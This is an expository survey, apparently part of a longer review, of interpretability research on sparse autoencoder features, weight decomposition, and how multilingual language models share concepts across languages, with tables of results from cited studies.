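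They compared their method with Matryoshka dictionaries and with OrtSAE, which penalises similar directions without using activations. The table gives averages over five runs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Fidelity measures how well the model's output is preserved when the reconstruction replaces the real activations, and 1 is perfect.

| Dictionary | Absorption | Latents per letter | Similarity to nearest latent | Fidelity |
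|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 19.1% | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 1.07 | 0.19 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.9615 |
| Consistency training | 6.6% | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.9628 |

Jin and colleagues say that consistency training had the best absorption score in these runs, but the Matryoshka absorption rate is only about half as high. Their stronger argument is that consistency training doesn't reduce fidelity. The Matryoshka method reduces it only slightly, though, and that loss may be worth accepting.

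The splitting results are weak evidence for comparing methods. The totals in the table range only from about 27 to 28.5 latents for 26 letters, and the margins of error overlap. First letters also rarely split, so they are a poor test of whether a method would keep a broad latent for dogs or mathematics.

Switching latents off is a closer test of the criterion of correct change. If a concept has its own latent, switching that latent off should remove the concept's influence and little else. One benchmark uses this method to remove a misleading association from a classifier. Matryoshka dictionaries scored 0.117 on it, consistency training 0.105 and Batch TopK 0.035, so Matryoshka dictionaries and consistency training both seem to produce latents that are more useful for interventions.

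Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, note that the latents of Matryoshka dictionaries can still be redundant or mix several concepts, and that they vary between training runs. They trained a dictionary of about 65,000 latents seven times, each time carrying over the encoder directions that mattered most to the model's predictions. Only 197 latents were selected in both of the last two rounds.

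*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each child latent has an assigned parent and can be active only when that parent is, so a "labrador" latent assigned to "dog" can't be active in its place. Parents must also reconstruct the input as well as they can without their children, much as in a Matryoshka dictionary. During training, Tree SAE regularly reassigns inactive children to parents that need more of them.

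On GPT-2 small, tree dictionaries did about as well as Matryoshka ones on splitting and absorption, and both did better than TopK. The tree dictionaries also reconstructed activations more accurately than Matryoshka or TopK dictionaries. Their main weakness was that many of their latents never became active. Cao and colleagues also tested the method from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which selects latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. This method reconstructed activations most accurately but had more splitting and absorption than TopK.

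Cao and colleagues also show that a latent can look like a parent without being one. One of their latents responds mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but is also weakly active whenever another latent responds to "Republican" or "Democrat". A test based only on when latents are active would classify party politics as a kind of time, so they also require the directions of both parent and child to match the child's concept. Some pairs fail this test even in a tree dictionary, which arranges latents into parents and children whether or not the model does, so a "dog" latent above a "labrador" latent is not enough to show that the model has a general concept of dogs.

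## Whether the split belongs to the network or to the dictionary

Suppose a dictionary has one latent for three bricks and another for three apples. The network itself may have two features, or it may have a single feature for "three" that the autoencoder split into two latents.

An intervention could help tell these cases apart. In a text about three bricks, a researcher could replace the "three bricks" latent's contribution to the model's activations with that of the "three apples" latent, at the same strength, and then ask how many bricks there are. If both latents contain one "three" direction that the network uses everywhere, the model should still answer "three", though it may become more likely to use words associated with apples. If later layers use the two latents separately, the model should answer less accurately. The swap has to happen early enough in the network, because near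 the output even separate counters can write their results along one direction.

Finer features in the network don't necessarily mean that a concept is fragmented. A network can have one feature for dogs and another for labradors, and still use the dog feature whenever its computation depends on whether something is a dog.

A dictionary can split a feature even when the data contain no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with just two clusters of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, across a wide range of sparsity penalties. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that an accurate dictionary must split a multidimensional feature into many latents if fewer latents can be active together than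 the feature has dimensions.

### Units that change with dictionary size

If latents were the network's own units, the set of latents should stabilize as dictionaries grow. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests this. The paper calls a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set would do), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit is made of smaller ones).

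Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by adding latents from a larger one. The experiments used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma-2-2B. If an added latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, the reconstruction improves. If the smaller dictionary already covered that information, the reconstruction gets worse because the information is counted twice. Such a latent can instead be swapped with its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

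Testing every combination would have taken too long, so latents were sorted by direction. In GPT-2, a latent counted as new if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were new. One of them responds to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Many of the extra latents in larger dictionaries therefore represent things that smaller dictionaries miss, rather than fragments of old latents.

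Some of the remaining latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that they combine concepts. To examine this, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's entries, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time.

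The network may still have a feature for Einstein, which could lie near "scientist" because the two are relevant to similar predictions. The meta-SAE is also a sparse dictionary, with the same incentives to split and combine, and it explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. Shi and colleagues add that it was fitted to the dictionary's weights, with no test of activations or interventions.

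The stitching experiments are still a good reason not to count a network's representations by counting latents, because the count depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### Dictionaries that differ only in random seed

Dictionaries of the same size can also contain different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

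Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent in one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. They used the same threshold but compared only decoder directions, as Leask and colleagues did in a smaller check.

| Study | Model | Latents | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 3,072 | 94% had a match in a second dictionary |
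| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% shared by two dictionaries; about 35% found in only one of nine |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% shared by two dictionaries |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 52% in at least 95% of the others; 10% in at most 5% |

These figures differ for several reasons. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, and that dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlap more than TopK ones. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, almost no latents were unstable with an L1 penalty, but those dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately. Longer training made the TopK dictionaries more stable only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of their latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

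The unstable latents mostly respond to rare surface patterns, such as fragments of words. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The individual unstable directions differed from run to run, but as a group they covered much the same region of activation space each time, so they weren't just noise.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. They placed 80 features freely in 32 dimensions and confined another 20 to a single plane. Nearly every dictionary recovered the 80, while the directions found for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In a case like this, the network determines the region, but the autoencoder's starting weights determine how the dictionary divides it. If one dictionary splits "three" by material and the next splits it by colour, neither split is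 good evidence about the network.

A split that appears in every training run could still come from the method, because the sparsity penalty favours absorption whatever the dictionary's starting weights. However, stable latents depend on the network to some extent, since most of them disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues applied the same procedure to a GPT-2 with random weights.

### The case for atomic features

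In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that a network can have a fixed set of features even though its dictionaries vary. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of feature directions, with at most K features active on any input, and that small groups of these directions never come close to cancelling out.

Their first theorem assumes that the features are rich as well as sparse. Every set of K features must occur together on some inputs, in enough different proportions that a few fixed mixtures can't cover them. Then no other dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer than K latents at a time. A dictionary with fewer latents in total than there are features must use at least 2K of them on some inputs. The original features are also the only dictionary of their size that never needs more than K latents per input. The theorem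 doesn't exclude a larger dictionary that also uses K latents per input.

Richness matters because it removes the advantage of combining concepts. A "three bricks" latent has only one direction, so it can replace "three" and "bricks" only if the ratio of their strengths never changes. But labradors never occur without dogs, so a family of this kind isn't rich. The first theorem therefore doesn't apply where absorption is most likely.

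According to the second theorem, a dictionary too small to hold every feature should contain the network's most common features if it has the right K and a loss close enough to the best possible. A larger one should contain those and others. This theorem assumes that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. A third theorem relaxes that condition for families of one parent and two children, as long as their strengths vary enough. It implies that a large enough dictionary has a separate latent for the parent and for each child, each active on the right inputs.

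If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features that a dictionary is guaranteed to recover grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations.

The theorems also assume that training finds a nearly optimal dictionary, which may not happen. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with nested features. None recovered the full set of true features, and none merged them. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but most latents pointed well away from any true feature. This is a problem for any theory of optimal dictionaries, including Dorrell's.

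Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two text-embedding models, one from Google and one from Nvidia. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector for use in tasks such as search. They trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents.

The first prediction was that latents in small dictionaries should persist in all the larger ones. Of the latents in dictionaries of size 4,096, 72.6 per cent in one model and 69.4 per cent in the other had a match in every larger dictionary. These figures can't be compared directly with the much lower agreement between seeds, because the largest dictionary has 32 times as many candidates for a match, whereas Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries of equal size. In both studies, latents that were active more often tended to be easier to find again, as the theory predicts.

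The second prediction was that dictionaries trained on different texts would overlap. Between 26 and 59 per cent of latents matched across five collections of text, one of which excluded datasets built from Wikipedia. Principal components, which also depend on the data, matched at most 15 per cent of the time.

The third prediction was that a parent concept that disappears as dictionaries grow would come back once they are large enough. This was the most surprising prediction because it contradicts the idea that larger dictionaries only divide concepts further. The table shows, for three longer prefixes, what share of texts activated the best latent for the prefix "a".

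| Latents in dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this by the number of latents the dictionary has available for the family. If it has only one, that latent responds to every "a" prefix. If it has a few more, there are latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" that each include some of the general "a" direction, but none that covers the whole family. If it has enough, there is a general latent as well as the narrow ones. Across the three hierarchies they tested (prefixes, places and species), average recovery at every level was best with the two largest dictionary sizes.

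However, the two largest dictionaries could also use up to 128 latents per text, while the four smallest could use only 32. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same limit as the largest, the general "a" latent no longer disappeared. The split at 2,048 latents therefore seems to have come from a limit the researchers set.

These results make a fixed set of features more plausible, at least for common concepts. But persistence across sizes has the same weakness as stability across seeds, because every dictionary had a similar objective. The experiments also can't show whether the network itself relies on one general "a" feature, because an embedding is the model's final output and no later layer uses it. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the internal activations of language models.

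### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

Another approach is to divide the network's weights, which perform the computation, instead of the activations that result from it. In April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

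Each term uᵢvᵢᵀ is a *subcomponent*. It measures how far the incoming activation points along vᵢ and adds a proportional multiple of uᵢ to the output. Δ is the remainder, which training keeps small. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training favours decompositions in which few subcomponents are necessary at a time. It also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the unnecessary ones are weakened or removed in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues try random combinations and ones that an adversarial search has chosen to change the output as much as possible.

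This requirement discourages artificial splits. Suppose the network has one counting mechanism and the decomposition divides it into a brick piece and an apple piece. Only the brick piece should be necessary on a text about bricks. But the two pieces read similar directions, so the apple piece also responds to bricks whenever training leaves it switched on, and their combined output is then too large. A sparse autoencoder avoids this problem because its encoder can keep the apple latent inactive on texts about bricks.

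Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition at capacities from half to four times that of their main version. The number of live subcomponents (those active at least once per million tokens) stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, and reconstruction and sparsity stayed about the same. For comparison, they trained *transcoders*, which imitate the model's MLP blocks using sparse latents. When they increased the transcoders' dictionaries from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion.

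The flat count is good evidence that the method doesn't keep creating artificial pieces when it has room for more, but it isn't evidence that concepts are unified. If the network had separate counters for bricks and apples, a perfect decomposition would find both, and its count would be just as flat. A constant count also doesn't show that each run found the same pieces.

Each subcomponent also belongs to a single matrix, so a mechanism that uses several matrices needs several subcomponents. Even within one matrix, two subcomponents can do similar work. In the model's second attention layer, one subcomponent responds to "it" and another responds to words such as "it" and "there" that often come before "is". Both interact with the same third subcomponent, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe the two interactions as having mostly overlapping roles. The count includes both subcomponents, whether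 or not they belong to one mechanism.

An edit to the weights comes closer to meeting the criterion of correct change. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, an account of the company's own research, describes a subcomponent that recognises the eyes in emoticons such as ;) and =). The researchers altered it to write the direction for the letter "o", and the model then predicted a shocked face after every kind of eyes. This one edit therefore had the intended effect in several contexts, though the contexts are very similar.

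The decomposition is also only approximately faithful to the model. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents estimated to have some importance, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. It held up fairly well under 20 steps of adversarial search, but after 160 steps its output bore little relation to the original's. These results somewhat weaken the argument against artificial splits, which depends on the output surviving any combination of removals.

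### The missing test of split latents

Makelov and colleagues also found splitting in GPT-2 small. In a task where the model must identify which of two people receives something, a two-way distinction about position was spread over at least ten latents. Most of these activated on separate small sets of prompts with no obvious theme. Shi and colleagues looked for a study showing that these latents have distinct causal roles and found none.

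Liu and Deng (2026) came close to the missing test in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, where they switched off single latents associated with particular words in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In 88 to 100 per cent of comparisons, this changed the model's score for the associated word more than switching off another latent of matched size. Individual latents can therefore have specific effects, but the study didn't compare latents from the same split. Two such latents could favour different words whether the split belonged to the network or to the dictionary. A "three bricks" latent would favour words about bricks even if the network had only one "three", because its direction also includes "bricks".

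*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines whether one latent has similar effects in different contexts, such as a Paris latent in questions about capitals and in comparisons of tourist destinations. Testing whether a concept is split would instead require comparing several latents that seem to correspond to it.

Removing one latent at a time may not be enough for this. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that when several latents carry a representation, removing one leaves the others, so the effect looks too small. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), removing one latent raised the model's estimate of its own error by between 0.19 and 0.61 on a logarithmic scale, across four dictionaries that differed only in seed. Removing the whole family of related latents gave larger and more consistent increases, between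 0.78 and 1.01.

Matching directions can also mislead. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows that a latent can point in the right direction but stay inactive when its feature is present. In this experiment on a toy model, reported by Shi and colleagues, 2 of 22 features with a very close match in direction had an inactive latent in a well-trained dictionary, and as many as 17 did in a degraded one. The overlap figures for different seeds and sizes mostly compare directions, so they may overstate how often two dictionaries would support the same intervention.

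Chanin and colleagues' spelling experiment may come closest to the missing test. The effect of their "short" latent on the model's answer came from the general S direction, so the dictionary seems to have split a single feature here.

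## Moving a concept from one language to another inside a model

Researchers can test whether a multilingual model shares a concept's representation across languages without relying on a dictionary's latents. They copy activations from the model's run on a text in one language into its run on a text in another, then check whether the concept transfers.

Languages suit this test because they express the same meaning in different tokens. Texts about three bricks and three apples both contain the token "three", so their activations might be similar for that reason alone. The words "small", "petit" and "小" have no token in common, so a model that represents them alike must have learned to do so from how people use them. (Some surface clues remain, such as names, loanwords and punctuation.)

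Similar activations are still weak evidence of a shared concept. In *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations over each sentence and compared English sentences with their translations in seven other languages. In the middle layers of two multilingual models, the cosine similarity was close to 0.9 for every language. One of the seven was Jinghpaw, which the models could barely translate. On BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation, Gemma 3 4B scored 1.2 translating Jinghpaw into English and 35.4 translating German into English. The rarer languages did differ from the others when Sakajo and colleagues examined how the tokens of a sentence are positioned relative to one another, which averaging hides.

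### Copying activations between translation prompts

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching, copying activations from one prompt to another, on Llama 2 7B, an open model trained mostly on English. Each prompt contained five single-word translations followed by a new word to translate. In their example, one prompt is for translating the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other is for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Because the prompts differ in both concept and output language, the model's answer shows which of these the copied activations carried.

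They first copied the activations at the last token, where the model produces its answer, from the book prompt into the lemon prompt. They did this one layer at a time for 200 pairs of prompts.

| Layer of the copy | Likeliest answer to the lemon prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Before layer 12, the copied activations carry neither the output language nor the concept. From layer 12, they carry the language, but the model still takes the concept from the French word in its own prompt. From about layer 17, they carry both. The model therefore determines the output language before the concept, and a researcher can change the language without changing the concept.

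This experiment never produced "book" in Chinese, which would require changing the concept and keeping the language. To produce it, Dumas and colleagues copied activations from the last token of the word to be translated, at a chosen layer and every layer after it. When copying began at layer 15 or earlier, the model usually gave the Chinese for "book". Starting after layer 15 was too late, because information was no longer passing from the word to the end of the prompt.

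Two other papers also separate language from content. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) traces the choice of output language to 92 of the 4,096 dimensions at one layer. Swapping only those 92 between prompts produced the answer in the other language about two thirds of the time, while swapping all the others never did. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* examines models that switch to the wrong language partway through an answer, and finds that one process maintains the language and another represents the meaning.

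### Averaging a concept over languages

These results are compatible with two hypotheses about how the model translates. Under the first hypothesis, the model represents "book" independently of language, and a separate circuit for each output language turns the concept into a word. Under the second, it represents only language-specific concepts, such as "book in German" or "book in French", and has a separate circuit for each ordered pair of languages. Ten languages would require 10 output circuits under the first hypothesis and 90 translation circuits under the second.

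Dumas and colleagues tried to decide between them by averaging. They took the activations for one concept from five prompts, with words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and put the average into a prompt for translating French into Chinese. If each activation is the sum of a concept part c and a language part l, the average is

c + (l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ + l₅)/5,

which leaves the concept intact. If concept and language are inseparable, the average should be a muddle of five different codes, and translation should suffer.

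The model gave the right Chinese word a higher probability with activations averaged over prompts with different language pairs than with activations from a single prompt. Averaging over several prompts with the same language pair did not produce this gain, so the gain depended on mixing languages. Five other models showed the same improvement, including one ten times as large and one trained specifically to be multilingual.

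The averages also worked outside translation. Dumas and colleagues inserted them into a prompt that asked for a definition, and the model wrote definitions about as good as, or better than, those it gave for the word itself. Averages from translation prompts and from definition prompts worked about equally well.

The averaging test rules out the simplest version of the second hypothesis, but perhaps not every version. "Book" might have a different direction in each of the five languages, each with its own route to the Chinese word. The average would then contain a fifth of each direction, and these five weak contributions might add up to a strong one. The design is also flawed because one of the five source words was already in Chinese, so the model could have been partly copying it.

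Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, avoided that flaw by leaving out English and both languages of the receiving prompt when they averaged activations. They used EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 256 pairs of concepts. They also required the whole word to be right, whereas Dumas and colleagues had measured only the probability of its first token, which "organ" and "organizer" may share. For most pairs of languages, the model produced the right word at least as often with the averaged activations as with an ordinary prompt.

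Körner and colleagues then read the answers to find the source of the gains. The French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. The model answered "avocado" when given the word itself, but "attorney", the expected translation, when given the average across languages, because the other languages don't share the ambiguity. The model also tended to copy the French "tour" unchanged, and patching made it answer "tower". Some of the benefit of averaging therefore comes from removing an ambiguity or discouraging copying, rather than from giving the model a cleaner concept. Still, it is hard to see how averaging could favor the shared meaning if the languages' representations had nothing in common.

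Patching also didn't fully replace the original word. When Körner and colleagues copied activations from a prompt with the same pair of languages, accuracy was no better than without patching and sometimes worse, which suggests that traces of the original word remained elsewhere in the prompt.

### The opposite of "small"

These experiments move a whole activation vector, so they show little about the steps between a word and an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to follow those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers traced which of a transcoder's latents influenced which others.

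The model used much the same circuit for all three prompts. Latents for smallness and for opposites were active in every language and fed into latents for largeness. A separate group of latents tracked the language, using cues such as the opening quotation mark. Near the output, both sets of signals combined in latents for producing a particular word in a particular language. The circuits were only partly shared. Of 27 latents in the groups the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, and 10 mattered enough to appear in the simplified diagram of every prompt.

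The researchers then changed each part of the computation separately:

- **Operation.** They suppressed the latents for opposites and activated latents for synonyms, which they had found with an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- **Operand.** They replaced the latents for smallness with latents for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave an opposite of "hot" in the right language.
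- **Language.** They replaced the latents that track the language. The model still gave an opposite of "small", but in the new language.

The changes to operation and operand nearly meet the criterion of correct change, because the researchers found them in English and they had the correct effect in French and Chinese. The operand swap is especially informative because it happens early, on the word itself, so the rest of the French and Chinese circuits had to compute the opposite of a concept that came from English.

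The swaps also required activations far above normal. The researchers set the synonym latents to six times their usual activation, and the answer changed only at about four times. That threshold was similar in all three languages, as expected if they share a mechanism, but such strong activations may push the model into states it never reaches on its own. Another limitation is that the latents for opposites work partly by changing where attention heads attend, an important step that the tracing could not follow.

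The researchers tested how general the sharing was by comparing paragraphs with their translations. For each pair, they divided the number of latents active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in between. According to Anthropic, the proportion of latents shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. Each model has its own dictionary, which could account for some of this difference. Sparse dictionaries also tend to merge things that occur together, such as "small" and "French", so the overlap may understate how much either model shares.

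In a follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) noticed that the overlap rises with the length of the text. This could have been because a longer text gives irrelevant latents more chances to be active in both versions. To check, they compared only the first sentences of English and French paragraphs, and then only the last. The last sentences of matching paragraphs overlapped more than the first, while those of unrelated paragraphs overlapped less. This preliminary result suggests that as the model processes more of a text, its representation becomes fuller and more similar across languages.

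### Latents for grammar

Words such as "small" have close equivalents in most languages. Grammatical categories are a harder test, because languages mark the plural or the past tense in very different ways. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They then trained a probe for each grammatical concept in each of 23 languages and found the 32 latents that most influenced each probe.

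The lists for the same concept in different languages overlapped by up to 50 per cent. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. When Brinkmann and colleagues switched off every latent listed for at least two languages, the accuracy of the probes for Llama 3 fell to 61 per cent, which they describe as near chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of those latents lowered accuracy almost as much, to 64 per cent.

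The overlap is less striking for two reasons. First, different concepts also shared latents, 13.9 per cent on average and 40.6 per cent for singular and masculine, which many languages mark on the same words. Second, the autoencoders were trained mostly on English text. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the autoencoders could reconstruct activations for other languages, but an autoencoder trained on little Turkish is unlikely to learn a latent for Turkish plurals alone. A shortage of language-specific latents could therefore reflect the autoencoders' training data.

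The probes show what can be read from the activations, so Brinkmann and colleagues also tested what the model does with them. While Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish, they set a single latent to a multiple of its highest normal activation. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, and usually left other grammatical properties unchanged. For some concepts, one latent was not enough. The right strength also varied with the concept and the language, so a latent for the plural may have the same meaning in two languages but slightly different effects.

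### One vector for translating into many languages

The translation operation also seems to be partly shared. A *function vector* is a summary of a task. To compute one, researchers show a model examples of the task, find the attention heads that contribute most to the right answer, and add up those heads' average outputs. Adding the vector to the model's activations can lead the model to perform the task without examples.

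Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, extracted function vectors from examples of English words translated into French, German or Spanish. They added each vector to three small models and measured how highly the models ranked the correct translations of 120 other English words in ten languages. The rankings improved in all ten, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. For "wallet", the Chinese and Portuguese translations were among the words that gained most in one model. The vectors therefore seem to carry an instruction to translate, but little information about the target language.

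This fits the head-level evidence that, depending on the model, six to eight of the ten most important heads were the same for every target language. Removing the vector's direction from the activations made translations worse across languages but changed scores on other benchmarks by at most one or two points.

However, a correct word that moves from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 counts as a large improvement on this measure, even though the model would still never produce it. All the vectors also came from translating out of English, so we can't tell from them whether translating from Hindi into Arabic uses the same heads.

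### Neurons that every language needs

None of this shows whether languages share weights in general or only in a few chosen tasks. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for shared neurons in 20 open models from successive generations. They defined a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix, and counted it as related to a language if removing it noticeably changed the model's output on text in that language. They called a neuron "shared" if it was related to all six languages studied, and "exclusive" to a language if it was related to that language but not to all six.

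Each group made up only about 0.3 per cent of a model's neurons, but switching off either one badly damaged the model's predictions. Switching off the same number of random neurons had very little effect. Chen and colleagues then compared the damage per neuron. In older models, such as LLaMA 1 and the Qwen1.5 series, it was about equal for shared and exclusive neurons. In the Qwen2.5 series, released within the same year as Qwen1.5, it was often several orders of magnitude greater for shared neurons.

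Chen and colleagues interpret this as the emergence of language-independent abstract thought, but the evidence supports a narrower claim. Their definition counts a neuron as exclusive even if it serves five of the six languages, so they are comparing neurons that are necessary for every language with neurons that are unnecessary for at least one. A neuron could also be necessary for every language for reasons unrelated to meaning, such as keeping activations within a workable range. Damage to performance in every language therefore doesn't meet the criterion of correct change.

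### What a successful transfer shows

When Dumas and colleagues moved the representation of "book" from a German prompt into a French one, the later layers turned it into the right Chinese word. This is good evidence that those layers can use the same representation from either language, but much weaker evidence about how that representation arose.

Some of the earlier steps have to be separate, because "Buch" and "livre" have different tokens and a model must learn to recognise each one. For a single word, this is little more than a lookup. For a task with more steps, it matters where the duplication occurs, as it does with separate counters that write their results along one direction. The operand swap in Claude is better evidence of shared computation than the translation experiments, because it changes the operand before the model has found the opposite.

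In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example of transfer without a shared mechanism. They used pairs of models that had each learned a single language from separate text, with no weights or vocabulary in common. They used translated sentences to calculate the rotation that best maps the activations of an English model onto those of a German one. They then copied rotated activations from the English model into the German model while it completed a sentence about a capital city. In most cases this made the German model assign a higher probability to the English model's answer, which they counted as a success whether or not the German model's own answer changed. The results were similar for other target languages.

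Here the two models certainly have separate mechanisms, yet a concept can pass between them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models align because both had to learn the structure of language and the information it carries. The rotation is an important difference from the work on multilingual models, where Dumas and colleagues copied activations unchanged. The languages inside one model therefore already use the same directions, which would not be expected of two unrelated models. Transfer without a rotation thus supports unity at the level of directions, but it doesn't show whether the languages share mechanisms or weights.

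### Whether the shared code is English

If languages share a code inside the model, that code could be English, the language that dominates most training data. The model would then translate its input into English, work in English and translate the result back. The evidence comes mainly from the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

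*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2 and found that its middle layers often yield English words even when the prompt and the answer are in other languages. It interpreted this as a bias towards English in a space of concepts, not as translation into English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), which also used the logit lens, is often cited for the view that models favour English internally.

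The answer depends a good deal on the tool. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same activations, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. They used the logit lens, a tuned lens that first learns to correct for the differences between middle and final layers, and a geometric method that learns which region each language's activations occupy and then identifies the region a new activation falls in. In the later middle layers of Llama 3.1, the logit lens gave a large share of the probability to English, while the geometric method already favoured the language of the prompt. In Apertus, a more multilingual model, both methods gave English little weight.

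Neither the lenses nor the geometric method can determine whether a representation belongs to any language, because each must divide its estimate among a list of candidate languages. A concept that belonged to no language would still appear as a mixture of several languages or as the nearest one.

The circuit in Claude suggests why English tends to be nearest. Its multilingual latents for largeness have stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" than to the equivalents in French or Chinese, which depend more on language-specific latents near the output. The logit lens skips the layers in between, so it would bypass much of the processing that turns the concept into French, and the direct connections to English would dominate the result. A shared representation can therefore produce English by default even if it is not itself English.

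Patching tests more directly whether the code is English. If it were, activations from English words should transfer best. Körner and colleagues took activations from prompts in which EuroLLM only had to copy an English word. When the output language was Chinese or Russian, these activations did no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes worse. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found the same kind of shared structure in models trained without any English.

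## How the training languages shape shared concepts

Models trained without any English still develop concepts shared across several languages, but the mix of training languages may influence when these concepts appear and what they contain. Most of the evidence is about directions in the activations, and some is about neurons.

### When shared concepts appear

A model might first learn separate concepts for each language and merge them later, much as grokking replaces memorised answers with a rule. Körner and colleagues tested this by repeating their patching experiment on 26 checkpoints saved during EuroLLM's training. English made up half of the data for the first 90 per cent of training. Spanish and French accounted for about 6 per cent each, Chinese 3 to 4, Russian and Polish 2 to 3, and Estonian and Finnish about 1.

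For most pairs of languages, the averaged activations did about as well as an ordinary prompt, or better, throughout training. For comparison, Körner and colleagues used activations from copying an English word, since English concepts should form first. Early in training, these did slightly better than the averages when the output was English. If separate concepts had formed well before shared ones, the averages should have lagged much further behind.

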